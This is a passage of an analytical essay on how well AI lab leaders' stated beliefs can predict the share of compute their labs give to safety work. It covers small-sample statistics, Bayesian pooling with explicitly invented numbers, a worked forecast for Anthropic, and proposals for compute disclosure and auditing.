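Suppose researchers studied 10,000 labs and found a correlation of 0.3, accurate to within 0.02, between leaders' beliefs and labs' safety shares. They would know the average relationship very precisely, but knowing a leader's beliefs would only slightly improve their forecast for a single lab. Beliefs would explain 9% of the variation in safety shares (0.3²), which would reduce the typical forecast error by about 5%, since √(1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.95. If labs' safety shares typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points, a forecaster who knew each leader's beliefs would typically miss by 4.8 points.

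Executives' beliefs would need a correlation of about 0.87 with how much labs devote to safety to halve the prediction error. A regulator who wants to know whether one lab will cut its safety team can't average out the error across other cases.

### Labs that share founders, staff and rules

The thresholds in the table assume that each lab is a separate case, but AI labs are too closely connected to meet that assumption. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In an account quoted by Contrary Research, Amodei describes a group within OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more compute but would also need alignment or safety work. Senior researchers still move between labs. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in the same week that John Jumper, known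 for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

The leaders' stated views are connected too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Two months later, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Those endorsements were largely one event, so recording them as four independent beliefs would overcount the evidence.

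Labs also copy each other's practices, which Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes as part of Anthropic's strategy. They face some of the same rules, too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several American states now require companies to publish their safety practices, and Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks it has joined overlap considerably.

An influence that affects every lab equally does little harm to a comparison between them. If a law added 2 percentage points to each lab's safety share, the differences would stay the same. Influences that only some labs share do more harm. If their common history makes OpenAI and Anthropic so similar that they amount to one case, the five American labs become four cases and the threshold rises to 0.950. If staff moves tie Google DeepMind to them just as closely, only three cases remain and the threshold rises to 0.997.

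Most labs have also had the same leader for nearly all of their history, so the leader's effect is as hard to separate from the firm's as it is in the company studies. If Anthropic's safety share is larger than Meta's, that could be due to Anthropic's early recruits or its customers' expectations rather than Amodei's beliefs. A change of leader would help to separate these causes, but Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely.

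### Watching labs over time, and from inside

Observing the same labs repeatedly may add little information, because a lab's safety share this quarter is probably close to its share last quarter. Five labs observed every quarter for five years give 100 observations. Suppose the safety shares in any two quarters at the same lab have a correlation of 0.8. Twenty quarters at one lab then provide about as much information about its usual share as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent observations. All 100 observations would be equivalent to about six independent ones.

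Repeated observation is more useful for comparing each lab with its own past. This controls for everything permanent about Anthropic, including the fact that Amodei runs it. A researcher can then check whether its safety share rose after he became more worried, and whether the share stayed the same over those months at a lab whose leader hadn't changed his mind. This only works if leaders change their minds at different times, and in 2026 they may not have, because one incident and one burst of public statements reached several labs within weeks.

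Someone inside a lab could learn things that no outside comparison would show, such as which options the leader considered, who objected, and the order of events. If internal documents showed that Anthropic's managers had decided to move 100 staff to safety work before Amodei changed his mind, his change of mind could not have caused the move. One well-documented decision can therefore rule out an explanation in one case, but it cannot show how common that explanation is across labs.

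Anthropic already publishes some evidence of this kind in a dated log of changes to its safety goals. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from mid-May to the end of September, because it wanted the resources for another goal it expected to do more for safety. The decision would not show up in a safety share, because the resources moved from one safety project to another.

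Outsiders who get access may not be able to publish everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A study of why Anthropic's leaders chose a particular safety budget would probably face both problems.

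### Combining public firms with a few labs

Researchers have plenty of evidence about other firms but very little about AI labs. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of how to apply findings from one population to another does not address errors from small samples. Bayesian statistics can handle these errors by combining an earlier estimate with new data, weighting each by how certain it is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers rate how worried leaders are about a danger on a five-point scale. The effect is how many percentage points the share of the budget spent on preventing that danger rises with each step up the scale. The estimated effect is 0.3 in studies of public firms (standard error 0.05) and 0.6 in a study of five AI labs (standard error 0.5).

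The calculation also needs the transfer uncertainty, which is the typical size of the gap the researcher expects between the effect in public firms and the effect at labs. Suppose it is 0.4.

1. As evidence about labs, the public-firm estimate has a variance of 0.05² + 0.4² = 0.1625. The variance of the lab estimate is 0.5² = 0.25.
2. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance, which is 6.15 for the public firms and 4 for the labs.
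3. The combined effect is (6.15 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 10.15, or about 0.42.
4. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √10.15, or about 0.31, so the 95% range is −0.20 to 1.03.

On these assumptions, there is about a 9% chance that greater worry lowers the safety share. The next table varies only the transfer uncertainty.

| Transfer uncertainty | Weight on public firms | Combined effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
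| 0 | 99% | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.34 | −0.03 to 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 61% | 0.42 | −0.20 to 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 0.52 | −0.32 to 1.35 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.60 | −0.38 to 1.58 |

Assuming that labs are just like public firms gives a precise positive effect, but the range includes zero once the transfer uncertainty passes about 0.17. Even a study of public firms large enough to have almost no standard error would leave the range in the main example at −0.20 to 1.03. Four times as much evidence about labs would halve the lab study's standard error, and if that study's estimate stayed at 0.6, the range would narrow to 0.10 to 0.93.

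### How could anyone choose the transfer uncertainty?

The data in the example cannot show how large the transfer uncertainty is. The two estimates differ by 0.3, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.5, so a difference of this size would be unsurprising whether the transfer uncertainty were zero or 0.8. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) examines methods for combining a possibly biased source with a more direct one, but with only one comparison between public firms and labs, the results of any such method would depend mostly on its assumptions.

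A researcher could start with how much the effect varies among ordinary firms. If it differed by about 0.1 between family firms and others, or between industries, then 0.1 would be a sensible minimum for how much it might differ at AI labs, because AI labs differ from all of these firms more than the firms differ from one another. How far above the minimum to go depends on which factors the studies didn't measure. In simulations, *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) found more bias when a treatment's effect depended more strongly on an unmeasured factor. At AI labs, the leader's opinion of rivals is such a factor, and it could reverse the effect.

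It may be easier to judge how likely worry is to lower the safety share than to choose a standard deviation for the transfer uncertainty. Before any data on labs, a standard deviation of 0.4 implies a 23% chance that worry lowers the share. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten would use about 0.23, and someone who thinks it is one in three would use about 0.69. In some models frightened competitors race, so one in ten looks overconfident.

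The result also depends on what effect one expects at labs before seeing their data. The example assumes that labs are equally likely to show a larger or a smaller effect than public firms. A sceptic who expected no effect at labs, with the same uncertainty, would get a combined estimate of 0.24 and a range of −0.38 to 0.85. An earlier estimate can pull down an exaggerated result from a small sample, but *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen one can leave the exaggeration in place or make it worse. The public-firm estimate may itself be too high, since boards choose leaders who suit their plans.

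Researchers should therefore publish the results for several values, as in the table, and choose those values before they see the lab data. Otherwise they could too easily pick the value that gives the answer they prefer.

### From the estimate to a forecast

A forecast of one lab's safety share should start from the last known figure rather than from the leader's beliefs. Labs almost never publish such a figure, but Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan assumed a safety share of 5% of all compute, which is about 9% on Anthropic's measure because that measure excludes compute for customers.

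The figure is a starting point only for compute. Anthropic points out that the compute share doesn't represent its total effort on safety, because safety research generally needs less computing power than training frontier models (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A single week may also be unusual, if a large training run was under way or had just ended.

A forecast that starts from the last known share already includes the effect of a leader's earlier beliefs. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in 2025, so any effect it had on compute was already part of the 6% in July 2026. Adjusting the forecast again because he is worried would count that belief twice, so only changes in his beliefs since July are new information.

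A forecaster might want to estimate what share of its research compute Anthropic will devote to safety in July 2027. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts annual growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If Anthropic's research compute grows at the same rate as its spending and its safety compute doesn't grow at all, the share will fall from 6% to 1.5% within a year. Keeping it at 6% would take four times as much safety compute. A manager who divides a growing budget by habit would probably come closer to keeping the share constant than the amount, so 6% is a reasonable first guess, but nobody can check this with only one snapshot.

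The forecaster then adjusts for what has happened since July. Incidents led Anthropic to move staff to safety work, and those people will want compute, so suppose this adds 2 percentage points. Suppose customer demand subtracts 1 point, because a lab short of processors will be reluctant to take them from paying customers. The forecast is then 7%.

Rules could override the effect of leaders' beliefs. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that labs devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. If a law set the minimum at 10%, a lab at 7% would have to raise its share to 10% whatever its leader believed. Beliefs would then matter only at labs whose leaders wanted to exceed the minimum or looked for ways around it.

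The adjustment for beliefs comes last. If Amodei had moved one step up the invented five-point scale since July, the combined estimate would add 0.42 points (range −0.20 to 1.03), raising the forecast from 7% to about 7.4%. Even this may be too much, because the incidents behind the 2-point increase also helped change his mind. The adjustment should include only what he does beyond what any leader would have done after the same incidents.

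A leader's beliefs sometimes deserve more weight than this. If a leader has just changed position, controls the relevant resource, and has said what the lab will do as a result, a forecaster should give the announcement more weight than any average over public firms. The announcement is also easier to check. A high p(doom) that a leader has repeated for years without committing to anything should hardly change the forecast.

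The forecaster should also give a range, record it, and later compare its accuracy with that of a simple forecast that the share will stay the same. If forecasts adjusted for leaders' beliefs aren't more accurate than the simple forecast over several years and labs, the forecaster should drop the adjustment.

### Which disclosures would help most

The most useful disclosure would be the equivalent of the 6% figure for other periods and other labs, using the same definition each time. If safety shares a year apart had a correlation of 0.9, knowing last year's share would cut the typical error of a forecast by 56%, compared with about 5% for knowing the leader's beliefs at a correlation of 0.3. Figures for past periods would be especially valuable because researchers could compare the share before and after a leader's change of mind without waiting for the next one.

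In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that outside evaluators monitor its figures and says it expects the figures to shift if labs coordinate a slowdown. The company also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

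*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed version. Each company would log its computing jobs and might publish the totals every two weeks. Each report might include an estimated error rate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly sampled projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results. In one of its examples, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse and 4% to research that doesn't advance capabilities.

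Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown, so their categories don't quite suit a study of safety spending. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they let some narrow product development count as non-capability work. A forecaster would need labs to separate safety from that product work. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An error of 6 percentage points of total compute would be larger than the whole 4% in the example.

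Compute figures will matter more as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A lab could greatly expand its safety research by running more AI agents without hiring anyone, and a count of safety staff would not show the growth. But some safety work still depends on a few people using little compute, so labs should publish both compute and staff figures.

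Labs could also give reasons when the figures change, as Anthropic does in its log for its safety goals. Their leaders could say how dangerous they think their rivals are, and what share of compute they would give to safety if those rivals slowed down. Those answers would be more useful than another p(doom), which would add little.
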